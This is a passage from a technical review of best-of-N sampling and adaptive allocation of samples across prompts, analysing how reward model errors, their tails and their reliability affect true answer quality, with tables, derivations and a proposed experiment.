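Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both outcomes for answers above a rising score threshold:

- **Heavy-tailed error.** Expected true reward returns to its ordinary average, so extreme selection achieves nothing. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof assumes that error is independent of true reward, that true reward has a finite mean, and that its upper tail is sufficiently thinner than that of the error. It also needs a condition slightly stronger than heavy tails.
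- **Light-tailed error.** Expected true reward rises without limit. This proof also assumes independence, requires the error's tail to shrink faster than any exponential curve, and requires true reward to have a finite mean but no upper limit.

Best-of-N differs slightly from selecting answers above a score threshold, but for large N the winner nearly always scores above a high threshold. *Whether or Where?* extends the threshold analysis to best-of-N, assuming that true reward has a maximum, which fits right-or-wrong answers. Suppose correct answers have a true reward of 1, wrong ones have 0, and half of all answers are correct. To reach the same high score, a wrong answer needs an error one point larger than a correct answer does. As N grows, the probability that the winner is correct approaches a limit that depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

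| Error | How much rarer is one more point of error, at extreme scores? | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ever rarer | Rises towards 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | Always 2.7 times rarer | Levels off at 73% |
| Heavy-tailed | Almost equally common | Returns to 50% |

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails and lies on the border between the other two cases.

Reaching these limits may take far more samples than is realistic. In simulations with up to 512 samples, *Whether or Where?* found that true reward clearly declined when errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail). With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. A stronger correlation between proxy and true reward delayed and reduced the decline but did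 not prevent it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that training with heavy-tailed proxy rewards can give a model an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at almost zero KL divergence, if the model produces extremely overrated answers on rare occasions. Best-of-N can't do this, because it makes any given answer at most N times as common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for one broad family of heavy tails, best-of-N raises proxy reward only as fast as a power of ln N. This limits how extreme the scores become, but it doesn't ensure that the winning answers are good.

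### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to also score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous.

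They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, using a method designed for attacks on language models. The best sequence scored only 1.9 points above the average. The Llama model would write it with a probability of about e^−1340, so best-of-N would never encounter it.

This evidence points to light-tailed error, although it comes from proxy rewards rather than the errors themselves. A sample of 16,000 texts also can't show much about answers rarer than one in 16,000. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail's shape for each prompt before deciding how cautiously to select an answer.

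### Error that depends on quality

If the errors are light-tailed, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured must have another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of answer quality, because the features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer bad.

The paper gives an example in which errors are unbiased and light-tailed, yet middling answers still fill the top of the score range. True reward is normally distributed, and the proxy score equals it except when true reward lies between −1 and 1. Those middling answers get normal errors with a spread of 2. Very high scores come almost entirely from them, because a large error is far more common than an equally large true reward. The paper gives the limit of expected true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because the best middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score.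 Either way, selecting for very high scores almost never yields an answer with true reward above 1.

*Whether or Where?* proves a general version of this result for normal errors whose spread depends on the true reward. If the errors spread most at one level of true reward, the selected answers tend towards that level as N grows. So if the spread is largest for the worst answers, best-of-N ends up choosing them, even though the errors average zero.

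The paper's simulations of this effect used true rewards between −1.73 and 1.73, with an average of 0. In four of the six settings where the proxy's errors varied less for better answers, true reward had clearly declined by 512 samples. The largest fall was 1.94 points, which left the selected answers worse than random ones. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

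Yano and colleagues' normal case is the same effect with only two levels of quality. Their finding that wrong answers' scores are often more spread out is therefore evidence against independence, although differences among the wrong answers may explain part of the spread.

The spread and upper tail of all the scores together don't show whether the top answers are correct, so a long tail can be harmless and a short one harmful. *Whether or Where?* tested whether the spread of the highest scores could predict where limiting N would improve accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.36, while a measure based on the correctness of the top answers scored 0.98. A limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests, so the 0.36 is imprecise and consistent with guessing.

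## Does unequal allocation select more reward model error than equal allocation?

The more samples a prompt gets, the more reward model error best-of-N selects on that prompt. An adaptive scheme therefore produces more overestimation on some prompts and less on others than equal allocation does, so total overestimation could rise or fall, and so could total true reward. No published paper seems to work out when each happens, but one can derive an answer from a simple model of reward model error, though real reward models may violate its assumptions.

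### The reliability condition

Suppose that within each prompt, an answer's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error. Both parts are normally distributed and independent of each other, and we measure both from the prompt's average. The reliability of the scores on that prompt is

reliability = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

If we know only an answer's proxy reward, the best estimate of its true reward is the reliability times the proxy reward. With a reliability of 0.5, an answer whose proxy reward is 4 points above average has an expected true reward 2 points above average.

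Suppose the best answer so far has score m. A new answer with a higher score S raises the best proxy reward by S − m and the expected true reward by reliability × (S − m). A new answer with a lower score changes neither. Each extra sample therefore raises expected true reward by the reliability times the increase in expected proxy reward, whatever the earlier scores were. This holds whether samples are allocated by a fixed split, a split based on pilot samples or a stopping rule.

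With a fixed number of samples N, and with E(N) again standing for the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the averages are

true gain = reliability × reward spread × E(N)

overestimation = (1 − reliability) × reward spread × E(N)

If every prompt has the same reliability, the split with the highest total proxy reward also has the highest total true reward. This split selects more error than an equal split, but true gain and overestimation rise by the same percentage. If reliability varies, the next sample should go to the prompt with the largest product of reliability and expected gain in proxy reward. Raman and colleagues' AdaBoN does not account for reliability because it maximises the unweighted sum of the best proxy rewards. Li and colleagues allow a weight for each prompt in that sum but do not link the weight to the reward model's accuracy.

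Noise in the scores makes such a rule give a prompt more samples, even though it also makes each extra sample less useful. Suppose a prompt's true rewards have a spread of 1. Without error, its scores would have the same spread. Errors with a spread of 2 raise the spread of the scores to 2.24, so the rule gives the prompt more samples, but they also cut the true reward that each extra sample adds by 55%.

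*Whether or Where?* proves that if errors are independent and normal, another sample is never harmful, whatever the distribution of true rewards within a fixed range. It also shows that expected true reward rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of true reward among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the error. This ratio equals the reliability at every score if true rewards are normal, but otherwise it changes with the score. For example, if answers are simply right or wrong and nearly all the highest-scoring ones are right, their true rewards hardly vary, so a still higher score adds almost nothing to expected true reward. A reliability measured on ordinary answers may therefore be wrong for the highest-scoring of 100.

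### Two prompts that share 128 samples

Consider two prompts, A and B. The reward model judges A well, while B's scores are mostly noise.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of true reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spread of error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reward spread | 1.12 | 2.06 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.06 |

If each prompt already has 64 samples, one more raises the expected best score by 0.0065 points on A and by 0.0120 on B. A rule based on scores would therefore give the next sample to B. But the extra sample raises the true reward by 0.0052 points on A and only 0.0007 on B, about a seventh as much.

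The next table compares three ways of dividing the 128 samples. Each figure is a total over both prompts, rounded separately.

| Split (A, B) | Proxy gain | True gain | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (64, 64) | 7.45 | 2.38 | 5.07 |
| Highest proxy reward (47, 81) | 7.50 | 2.28 | 5.21 |
| Highest true reward (109, 19) | 6.64 | 2.49 | 4.15 |

The proxy-optimal split selects more error than the equal split, but it loses only 4% of the true reward, even though B's scores are 94% noise. The loss is small because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of samples, so removing 17 samples from A reduces its gain by only about 5%. Reallocation adds less than 3% to the overestimation already present under the equal split.

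AdaBoN's usual settings would give nearly the same split. The pilot would use three quarters of the budget, or 48 samples per prompt. If the remaining 32 samples all went to B, B would get 80 in total and the other prompt 48.

The loss grows with the noise. If B's errors have a spread of 10 instead of 2, the proxy-optimal split gives A 16 samples and B 112, and true gain is 24% lower than under an equal split. The loss is also larger with small budgets, because the first few samples on a prompt matter most. With the original prompts and a budget of 16 samples, the proxy-optimal split is 6 for A and 10 for B, and the loss is about 9%.

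Under these assumptions, no split makes users worse off than a single sample per prompt would. Samples allocated to B improve its answer very slightly, but they would improve A's answer more.

### The same scores can hide opposite cases

Now suppose that B's wide spread comes from real differences in quality, with a true spread of 2 and an error spread of 0.5. Its reward spread is still 2.06, so its scores look the same as before and the proxy-optimal split is still 47 and 81. The split now raises true gain by 1%, from 6.64 to 6.71, and slightly lowers total overestimation, because B is now the more reliable prompt. The best split, 43 and 85, is barely better.

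Many combinations of quality and error could produce these two sets of scores. The table shows how the true gain changes in each case when the split goes from 64/64 to 47/81.

| What lies behind the scores | Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Change in true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mostly quality, B mostly error | 0.80 | 0.06 | −4.0% |
| True spread of 0.5 on both | 0.20 | 0.06 | −2.0% |
| Same reliability on both | Any | Same as A | +0.6% |
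| Both mostly quality | 0.80 | 0.94 | +1.0% |
| Error spread of 1 on both | 0.20 | 0.76 | +2.6% |

If the reward model's errors are the same size on every prompt, a wider reward spread must come from greater variation in quality. The scores are then more reliable on prompts with a wider spread, and a scheme that allocates samples by score should, if anything, shift more samples to those prompts than it does. If quality instead varies equally on every prompt, a wider spread must come from larger errors, and the scheme shifts samples to the prompts where the scores are less reliable.

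The reallocation can help even if B is less reliable than A. With A's reliability at 0.80, the 47–81 split beats the equal split as long as B's reliability is above about 0.59. However, the possible loss of true reward in this example (0.10) is larger than the possible gain (0.06). If B were sometimes mostly noise and sometimes mostly quality, as in the two versions above, it would have to be mostly quality at least 60% of the time for the reallocation not to lower true reward on average.

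These percentages are all small, and so is the benefit of adaptive schemes. Raman and colleagues found that AdaBoN did about as well as equal allocation with a 20% larger budget. If scores are normally distributed, going from 120 to 144 samples per prompt raises the expected gain in score by only about 2.5%.

### Does reliability vary between prompts?

Allocating samples according to reward model scores goes wrong only if the scores' reliability varies between prompts and is lower where their spread is wide. There is some evidence that reliability varies. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, screened nine reward models on graduate-level science questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved less than 20% of the time. A random correct answer outscored a random wrong one 44–52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On competition mathematics problems with similarly low success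 rates, the correct answer scored higher 76% of the time with the best reward model and 60% with the next best.

The scores on those science questions carried almost no information about correctness, so their reliability was close to zero. A scheme that gives hard questions more samples would add samples where the reward model's scores barely help identify correct answers. Bae doesn't report how widely the scores on these questions were spread, so it is unclear whether a scheme that allocates samples by spread would also give these questions more.

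Bae also tested which sets of prompts benefit most from unequal allocation, comparing the best possible split with an equal one. When Bae measured success on a collection of mathematics answers by the scores of two reward models, unequal allocation helped more for sets whose prompts differed more in how much they stood to gain from sampling, with partial correlations of 0.50 and 0.76. When Bae measured success on the same answers by correctness, the correlation between these differences and the benefit was −0.44, and the benefit depended mainly on the prompts' overall difficulty.

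So a batch whose scores make it look well suited to reallocation may not be well suited when judged by correctness. This is not a direct test of reliability, because Bae counted a problem as solved if any of its samples was correct, even if the reward model would not have chosen that sample.

To settle this, researchers would have to estimate reliability and reward spread separately for many prompts and measure how they are related. A gold reward model would make this possible for open-ended requests, but it would miss any errors it shares with the proxy.

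### Total pressure falls while its peak rises

Unequal allocation can lower the average KL divergence, which measures how strongly selection acts. By the standard formula, 64 samples on each of two prompts give a KL divergence of 3.17 on both. With 120 samples on one and 8 on the other, the values are 3.80 and 1.20, and the average drops to 2.50.

The average falls because KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N, so the prompt that loses samples has a larger drop in KL divergence than the other prompt's rise. Except at the very smallest budgets, any unequal split has a lower average than an equal split of the same total. The error term in Huang and colleagues' worst-case bound also falls on average, since it grows with √N, which is 8 on both prompts under the equal split and averages 6.9 under the unequal one.

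The result depends on the measure. Mroueh also gives a formula, N − 1 − ln N, for the KL divergence in the reverse direction, which averages over the model's ordinary answers instead of the selected ones. This divergence mostly reflects how rare selection makes the answers it disfavours. With unequal allocation, its average rises slightly, from 58.8 to 59.6. Unequal allocation therefore doesn't reduce every kind of shift or greatly increase the total, but it clearly concentrates the pressure on the favoured prompts.

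That concentration can do harm if extra samples lower true reward on the prompts that receive them. Independent normal errors rule this out, but other errors don't. For the two earlier prompts on Gao and colleagues' curve with α = 1, gold reward peaks at about 12 samples on the fragile prompt (β = 0.4) and keeps rising far beyond any realistic budget on the robust one (β = 0.1).

With 64 samples each, the two prompts have a total gold reward of 1.98. If the fragile prompt gets 120 samples and the robust one gets 8, the total falls by 0.57 to 1.41. Overoptimization on the fragile prompt accounts for only 0.08 of that drop, and the smaller sample for the robust prompt accounts for the other 0.49. Even when an adaptive scheme samples a prompt well past its turnover point, most of the lost reward may come from the prompts that get fewer samples.

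*Whether or Where?* gives an exact expression for the value of the next sample, which requires no normal curves. If Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile u, sample number N + 1 adds

∫ u^N × (1 − u) dQ(u)

A new answer moves the selection past percentile u only if all N earlier answers are below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one is above it, which has probability 1 − u. The product of these probabilities is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of the 65th sample on true reward therefore depends mainly on whether true reward is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile, and the effect of the 121st on whether it is rising or falling around the 99.2nd. A scheme that uses only scores can calculate how much proxy reward rises there, but not whether true reward also rises.

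An allocation rule that follows reward spread may even give more samples to prompts that reach their turnover point sooner. In the case with normally distributed scores from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, a wider spread in the wrong answers' scores lowers the turnover point and also widens the prompt's overall reward spread. Suppose half of the answers are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a spread of 1, and the wrong answers have a mean of 0. If the spread of the wrong answers rises from 1.2 to 1.4, the overall spread rises by about 9%, from 1.21 to 1.32. The rule would then give the prompt a few more samples, even though the paper's rough estimate of the turnover point falls from 268,000 samples to 23.

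### Selecting an opening and then an answer

Reward model errors matter more when only one answer is chosen from all the samples. Suppose A and B are now two openings of an answer to the same prompt, with the same average quality, and the spreads describe their continuations. Scaling-Law Guided search would predict a higher maximum for B and draw nearly all of its remaining samples from B. The true gain would be about 0.3 points, compared with about 2.3 if it had chosen A.

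An equal split wouldn't help, though. With 64 continuations of each opening, the best-scoring continuation of B almost always outscores the best one of A, so the true gain is again about 0.3. When A and B were separate prompts, each kept its own answer, so the noise on B reduced the true gain by only a few percent. Within one prompt, the search keeps only one answer, which nearly always comes from B however the samples are divided.

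The search also selects twice, first among openings and then among continuations, and each selection can favour reward model errors. To see how much this adds, suppose that differences between openings and differences between continuations each contribute a spread of 1 to the score. With a total budget of 1,000 samples, Li and colleagues' theory then recommends about 72 openings with 7 pilot samples each, which leaves about 496 samples for the chosen opening. Suppose also, generously, that the pilot always finds the opening with the highest average score.

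| Where the errors are | Best-of-1,000: true gain | Best-of-1,000: overestimation | Search: true gain | Search: overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the variance in both steps | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| All differences between openings | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.03 | 2.39 |
| All differences between continuations | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.39 | 3.03 |

Selecting twice raises overestimation by 4% to 32%, but it never lowers true gain in these cases. It performs best when all the errors are in the openings. Ordinary best-of-N then keeps selecting answers because the reward model favours their openings, while the search settles on one opening and compares only its continuations, which the reward model scores correctly.

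These cases assume that all openings have equally noisy continuations. If they don't, a high predicted maximum may just mean that the reward model is erratic after that opening, as in the example with A and B. Li and colleagues treat the reward model's score as the quantity to maximise in their experiments, and they list the errors of imperfect reward models as a topic for future work.

Luck in the pilot samples can also inflate a predicted gain, even if the scores contain no error. Bae's earlier paper, *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026), examined how to divide attempts between route-planning problems, where route lengths are known exactly. When the same samples were used to choose the allocation and measure its benefit, the apparent gain was 2.2–2.6%. Bae later used exact calculations to put the true gain at 1.1–1.6%.

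The earlier paper recommends deciding the allocation on one part of the samples and measuring the gain on the rest. In this case that overcorrected, giving gains of only 0.2–0.5%, because half of the samples are too few to measure the full benefit of a large budget. Bae has withdrawn the original conclusion that there was no detectable gain. Splitting the samples is meant to remove the effect of luck, which adds to the reward model's own errors when a scheme uses one to score answers.

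### What a stopping rule returns

A stopping rule with a fixed threshold draws answers until one scores at or above the threshold, then returns it. The returned answer is a random draw from all the answers that meet the threshold, so its average quality is the same whether it took one draw or 300 to find.

Beirami and colleagues work out how this rule changes the distribution of answers. If a share w of the model's answers reaches the threshold, the rule needs 1/w draws on average. Each passing answer becomes 1/w times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/w). If one answer in 64 passes, the KL divergence is 4.16, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64. If scores are also normally distributed, the returned answer scores on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64.

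The stopping rule thus selects more strongly than best-of-N with the same average number of draws. In the model with normal errors, it raises both true gain and overestimation by about 7%. Beirami and colleagues conclude that such rules raise reward more than best-of-N for the same computation, while best-of-N has a higher win rate for the same shift away from the language model's usual answers.

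Stopping early gives no special protection against badly overrated answers. Suppose again that one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the highest possible score. A rule that stops at the first answer above the 99th percentile draws 100 answers on average and returns a worthless one 10% of the time, compared with 9.5% for best-of-100. However, the fixed threshold keeps the risk at 10% no matter how long the search lasts, while the risk for best-of-N grows with N and reaches 63% at 1,000 answers.

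How a stopping rule divides samples between prompts depends on its type of threshold. The average numbers of draws for the original prompts A and B are as follows.

| Stopping rule | Draws on A | Draws on B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 2 points above the prompt's average score | 27 | 6 |
| Stop once the next draw would add less than 0.01 points on average | 42 | 72 |
| Stop at the prompt's 98th percentile | 50 | 50 |

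A rule that weighs expected gain against a fixed penalty favours B in almost the same proportion as the proxy-optimal split. A percentile threshold favours neither prompt. A threshold set a fixed number of points above the average score favours A, the more reliable prompt, because noise soon pushes one of B's answers over it. But this depends on knowing the average score. If the threshold is a raw score and the reward model scores every answer to B 2 points lower, the average number of draws on B rises from 6 to 38. Kalayci and colleagues reject fixed raw thresholds for this reason. Their own rule estimates its threshold while sampling, so the answer it returns only approximates a draw from above a fixed threshold.

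When all prompts share a threshold, the most samples can also go to the prompts where a passing answer is least likely to be correct. Suppose every correct answer passes, along with 5% of wrong ones. On a problem the model solves half the time, sampling stops after about 2 draws on average, and the returned answer is correct 95% of the time. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, sampling takes about 17 draws on average, and the returned answer is wrong 83% of the time.

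Bae tested shared thresholds with real reward models on problems that the Llama model solved less than 30% of the time. The budget averaged two attempts per problem, and a problem got no more attempts once one of its answers passed the threshold. Each threshold let through about 5% of wrong answers. On competition mathematics, the best reward model accepted a correct answer for 12.6% of the problems and a wrong one for 7.2%. InternLM2, a weaker reward model, accepted a correct answer for 2.1% and a wrong one for 8.2%. On the science questions, ArmoRM accepted a correct answer for 1.0% of the problems and a wrong one for 7.8%.

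## Have adaptive schemes been tested against true quality?

Most tests of adaptive schemes use the same reward model to select answers and to judge them. A scheme that gave its extra samples to prompts whose answers the reward model overrates would do well on such a test, because overrated answers have high scores. To detect this problem, researchers need to judge the answers with something other than the reward model that selected them. Among the main schemes, only BEACON, the stopping rule of Wan and colleagues, has been tested this way.

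| Scheme | What selects the answer | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, code and mathematics | Correctness check | Correctness |
| Damani and colleagues, chat | Reward model | Proxy reward |
| AdaBoN | Reward model | Proxy reward |
| Scaling-Law Guided search | Reward model | Proxy reward |
| Kalayci and colleagues | Reward model | Proxy reward, partly converted to acceptance rates |
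| BEACON | Reward model | Proxy reward, correctness and judged preference |

In their code and mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, so a wrong answer could never displace a correct one. They acknowledge that a check for correctness is usually unavailable and that a reward model may be the practical substitute.

Li and colleagues tested Scaling-Law Guided search on 100 competition problems with known answers, but their main results give only the sum of the highest reward model scores. They repeated one comparison with a second reward model, but that model both guided the search and scored its results, so it did not independently check the first. They could have counted how many of the selected solutions were correct without generating new samples.

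Kalayci and colleagues calculate their acceptance rate from reward model scores, though they intend it to approximate the chance that a user would accept an answer. Raman and colleagues also use only proxy reward to compare AdaBoN with equal allocation, including when equal allocation has a larger budget.

### BEACON's accuracy and preference results

Wan and colleagues measured accuracy on 120 competition-style mathematics problems. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automated judge compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's reference answers. The table gives the results with a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, with the average number of samples BEACON used in brackets.

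| Language model | Accuracy, 1 sample | Accuracy, 32 samples | Accuracy, BEACON | Win rate, 1 sample | Win rate, 32 samples | Win rate, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% (15.8) | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% (14.5) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% (6.5) | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% (7.8) |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% (5.0) | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% (4.0) |

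BEACON kept 89–96% of the accuracy gain from drawing 32 samples and 81–90% of the win-rate gain. The higher proxy rewards therefore came with better answers. But BEACON used far fewer samples than the method it was compared with, so these figures don't show whether it distributed them well. Giving every Qwen prompt seven samples might have worked just as well.

Wan and colleagues also adjusted the penalty per sample until BEACON's average number of samples matched a fixed N. They report higher accuracy for BEACON at the same average, which counts against the idea that misdirected samples cancel out the benefit. But some of that benefit probably comes from stopping after a lucky draw rather than from moving samples between prompts. With only 120 problems, each problem changes accuracy by about one percentage point, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

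In a separate calibration table, accuracy rises from 47.8% with an average of 4.1 samples to 52.9% with 12.8 and 54.2% with 28.4. Average accuracy shows no sign of falling in that range. Since BEACON never draws more than 32 samples, these tests can't detect failures that appear only with hundreds or thousands of samples.

BEACON also produced training data for seven rounds of fine-tuning, and the resulting accuracy was similar to that with best-of-16. But in that experiment, Wan and colleagues doubled the positive scores of correct answers and halved those of wrong ones, which removes much of the overestimation in a reward model's unadjusted scores.

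### Which problems deserve more attempts?

Bae's *Give Up to Get More* (November 2026) uses stored answers whose correctness is known to find the best way to divide attempts, then adds errors to the correctness check. Most of the data come from a public collection with 10,000 answers per problem.

Without a check during sampling, the number of attempts for each problem has to be fixed in advance. If a problem's pass rate is p, and r = −ln(1 − p), the number of attempts that solves the most problems is

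attempts = ln(r/λ) / r

or zero if r is below λ. The budget determines λ, which is roughly the gain from the last attempt worth making. With λ = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Pass rate | Attempts |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0 |
| 6% | 3.4 |
| 13% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 1.7 |

At this budget, the best allocation therefore gives the most samples to problems of intermediate difficulty and none to the hardest. With a larger budget, the problems that get the most samples are harder, as Damani and colleagues also found.

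Among 221 papers on dividing computation between inputs, Bae found at least 13 methods that simply give harder problems more attempts. On problem sets with average pass rates below 10%, the best such rule captured at most 13% of the possible gain over equal allocation, even when given the true pass rates. It captured at least half on sets with average pass rates of 27% or more. An adaptive scheme can therefore waste samples on hard prompts even if the reward model makes no errors, so a test of how those errors affect the scheme has to separate their effect from that of the allocation rule.

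### What a good prior adds

If a checker can confirm each success, each new attempt can go to a problem that is still unsolved. The simplest policy, round-robin, tries the unsolved problems in turn. Bae compared it with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible pass rate for each unsolved problem from what is known so far and attempts the problem with the highest draw. Each failure lowers that problem's estimated pass rate.

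Thompson sampling did no better than round-robin when it had no information to tell the problems apart in advance. Bae then gave it a prior, an initial estimate for each problem based on how often a related language model had solved it. On the hardest set, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%.

The gain depends on the quality of the prior. Bae added noise to the prior and measured its rank correlation with the true pass rates (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The gain fell from 12.2 points at a correlation of 0.93 to 4.2 points at 0.67 and 0.6 points at 0.42, and was slightly negative at 0.29. When strong language models judged difficulty from the problem text, their ratings correlated at only 0.36–0.40 with the pass rates of the weakest models, and the gain was at most 1.7 points.

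A prior can also hurt performance. On new answers from Qwen models, it raised the weakest model's score by about 2 points at four attempts per problem. For a stronger model that already solved most problems, it lowered the score by 1.6 points at four attempts and 4.2 at 16, because it withheld attempts from the few remaining hard problems. Mixing the prior with a common estimate for all problems reduced these losses.

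### What happens when the checker makes mistakes

Bae then made the checker accept a fixed percentage of wrong answers. A problem left the pool once the checker accepted an answer, right or wrong. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Pythia 1.4B.

| Wrong answers accepted | Round-robin: problems solved | Round-robin: problems with a wrong answer accepted | Thompson sampling with prior: extra problems solved | Thompson sampling with prior: problems with a wrong answer accepted |
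|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% | 0% | +11.1 points | 0% |
| 1% | 13.6% | 15.4% | +10.1 points | 17.3% |
| 2% | 14.2% | 30.3% | +6.7 points | 31.3% |
| 5% | 12.7% | 79.4% | +0.6 points | 78.4% |

At a false acceptance rate of 5%, even an unsolvable problem leaves the pool after 20 attempts on average. With a budget of 16 attempts per problem, nearly every problem gets an accepted answer whichever policy is used, so a better order can help only a little.

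The last column, which matters most for the question of misdirected effort, shows that the adaptive policy accepted wrong answers on almost the same share of problems as round-robin did. Nearly every attempt on this set is wrong, so if the false acceptance rate is 1% on every problem, an average of 16 attempts per problem produces about 0.16 false acceptances per problem, no matter which problems receive the attempts.

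With more attempts per problem, the checker must accept a smaller share of wrong answers. For this model, about half of the largest possible gain remains when the number of attempts per problem times the false acceptance rate is 0.25, which means a rate of about 1.6% with 16 attempts and 0.4% with 64. Rejecting correct answers reduced the gain much less. When the checker rejected 20% of them, the gain from the prior was 12.1 points, about the same as with no errors.

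### Results with real reward models

Bae's test of shared thresholds on hard problems used real reward models as checkers and also measured how much the prior helped. With two attempts per problem on competition mathematics, the prior added 2.5 points with a perfect checker, 1.1–1.7 points with the best reward model (a Qwen model that scores individual reasoning steps), and 0.2–0.9 points with the weaker InternLM2. The ranges cover thresholds that accept 1% and 5% of wrong answers. On graduate-level science questions, the prior was so weak that using it lost 2.7 points even with a perfect checker, so that test is weak evidence about reward model errors.

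The round-robin results at two budgets also give a rough estimate of how often the answers added by longer sampling are wrong. With two attempts per competition problem and the 5% threshold, 36% of the answers the Qwen model accepted were wrong. Of the additional answers it accepted when the budget rose to 16 attempts, about 48% were wrong. For InternLM2, the figures were 80% and 82%. So with Qwen, the better reward model, answers were less reliable for the problems that stayed in the pool longest. These problems may simply have been harder, which would make a correct answer less likely to appear before a wrong one passed.

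### Why uniform errors don't change where to sample

Suppose the checker accepts a share α of wrong answers and rejects a share β of correct ones. If a problem's pass rate is p, then for each attempt

chance of acceptance = p × (1 − β) + (1 − p) × α

chance of accepting a correct answer = p × (1 − β)

Bae shows that the best order is to attempt the problems with the highest value of the second expression first, and this expression does not include the false acceptance rate α. If β is the same for every problem, the order depends only on p, as it would with a perfect checker, though the checker's errors still reduce how much a good allocation can gain.

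The order also stays the same if an allocation rule is based only on how often the checker accepts answers. The acceptance rate is α + p × (1 − α − β), which rises with p as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. A poor reward model therefore doesn't necessarily send samples to the wrong prompts. This is the clearest argument against a systematic steering effect, but it holds only if the error rates are the same on every prompt.

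Suppose instead that they differ, and that the checker never rejects a correct answer:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of acceptance per attempt | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 92% | 5% |

A rule that learned from past acceptances would try B first, although an attempt on A is ten times as likely to produce an accepted correct answer. Given the true pass rates, the rule would choose A. If a wrong answer did a tenth as much harm as a correct answer did good, B would not be worth attempting.

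A stopping rule would instead draw about nine answers on A and five on B before accepting one. B, the unreliable problem, would get fewer samples, but the accepted answer would usually be wrong. Errors that differ between prompts can therefore give unreliable prompts either more or fewer samples, depending on the scheme.

In practice, error rates differ between subjects. With thresholds that accepted 5% of wrong answers in each subject, the Qwen reward model accepted 54% of correct answers on the hard mathematics problems and 3% on the hard science questions. The share of attempts that were correct was almost the same, at 13% in mathematics and 12% in science, so an attempt in mathematics was nearly 20 times as likely to produce an accepted correct answer.

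Damani and colleagues had a similar problem while training their predictor. Their automatic checker marked some correct mathematics answers wrong because of formatting, for example when the model wrote 25/2 and the reference answer was 12.5. The predictor then learned to treat some easy problems as unsolvable, so the allocation gave them very few samples. Adding a language model as a second checker largely fixed this. The checking errors did change where samples went, but they were rejections of correct answers, not overestimates of wrong ones.

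Bae's conclusions apply to recurring tasks with a programmatic check, such as unit tests. Bae makes no claim about learned verifiers, new user queries or open-ended writing, the cases where people most need a reward model.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published evaluation seems to measure how the overestimation of selected answers varies with the number of samples drawn for each prompt. Researchers could do this with existing answers. One public set has about 1,800 labelled answers to each of nearly 500 mathematics problems, and Bae has already analysed reward model scores for it. The answers that Yano and colleagues scored for their study of score tails would also work.

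The experiment could work as follows:

1. Use half of each problem's answers to fit a curve that predicts the chance of correctness from the proxy reward. Let the curve's level vary between problems but keep its slope the same. The selected answers will then be correct less often than predicted on problems where the reward model is less reliable than usual.
2. With the other half, run an adaptive scheme and equal allocation on the same total budget. Repeat this many times with the answers in random order.
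3. For each selected answer, subtract its actual correctness (1 or 0) from the predicted chance. Average this overestimation for each problem and plot it against the average number of samples the problem received.
4. Repeat the analysis after shuffling the adaptive scheme's sample counts among problems with similar pass rates.

The shuffle is necessary because overestimation tends to grow with the number of samples even if the scheme chooses problems at random, so a rising line on the plot would be weak evidence of steering. If there is steering, overestimation should be higher under the real allocation than under the shuffled one. Shuffling only among problems with similar pass rates prevents differences in difficulty from producing the same pattern.

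Averaging over repeated runs matters most for stopping rules. In a single run, an overrated answer can end the search early, which makes short searches look unreliable even if the problem is ordinary.

Measuring accuracy would then show whether any steering does harm. An adaptive scheme could select more overestimated answers than the shuffled version and still solve more problems than equal allocation, if the extra samples also found enough correct answers. If it selected more overestimated answers and solved fewer problems, the concern would be justified for that scheme and reward model.

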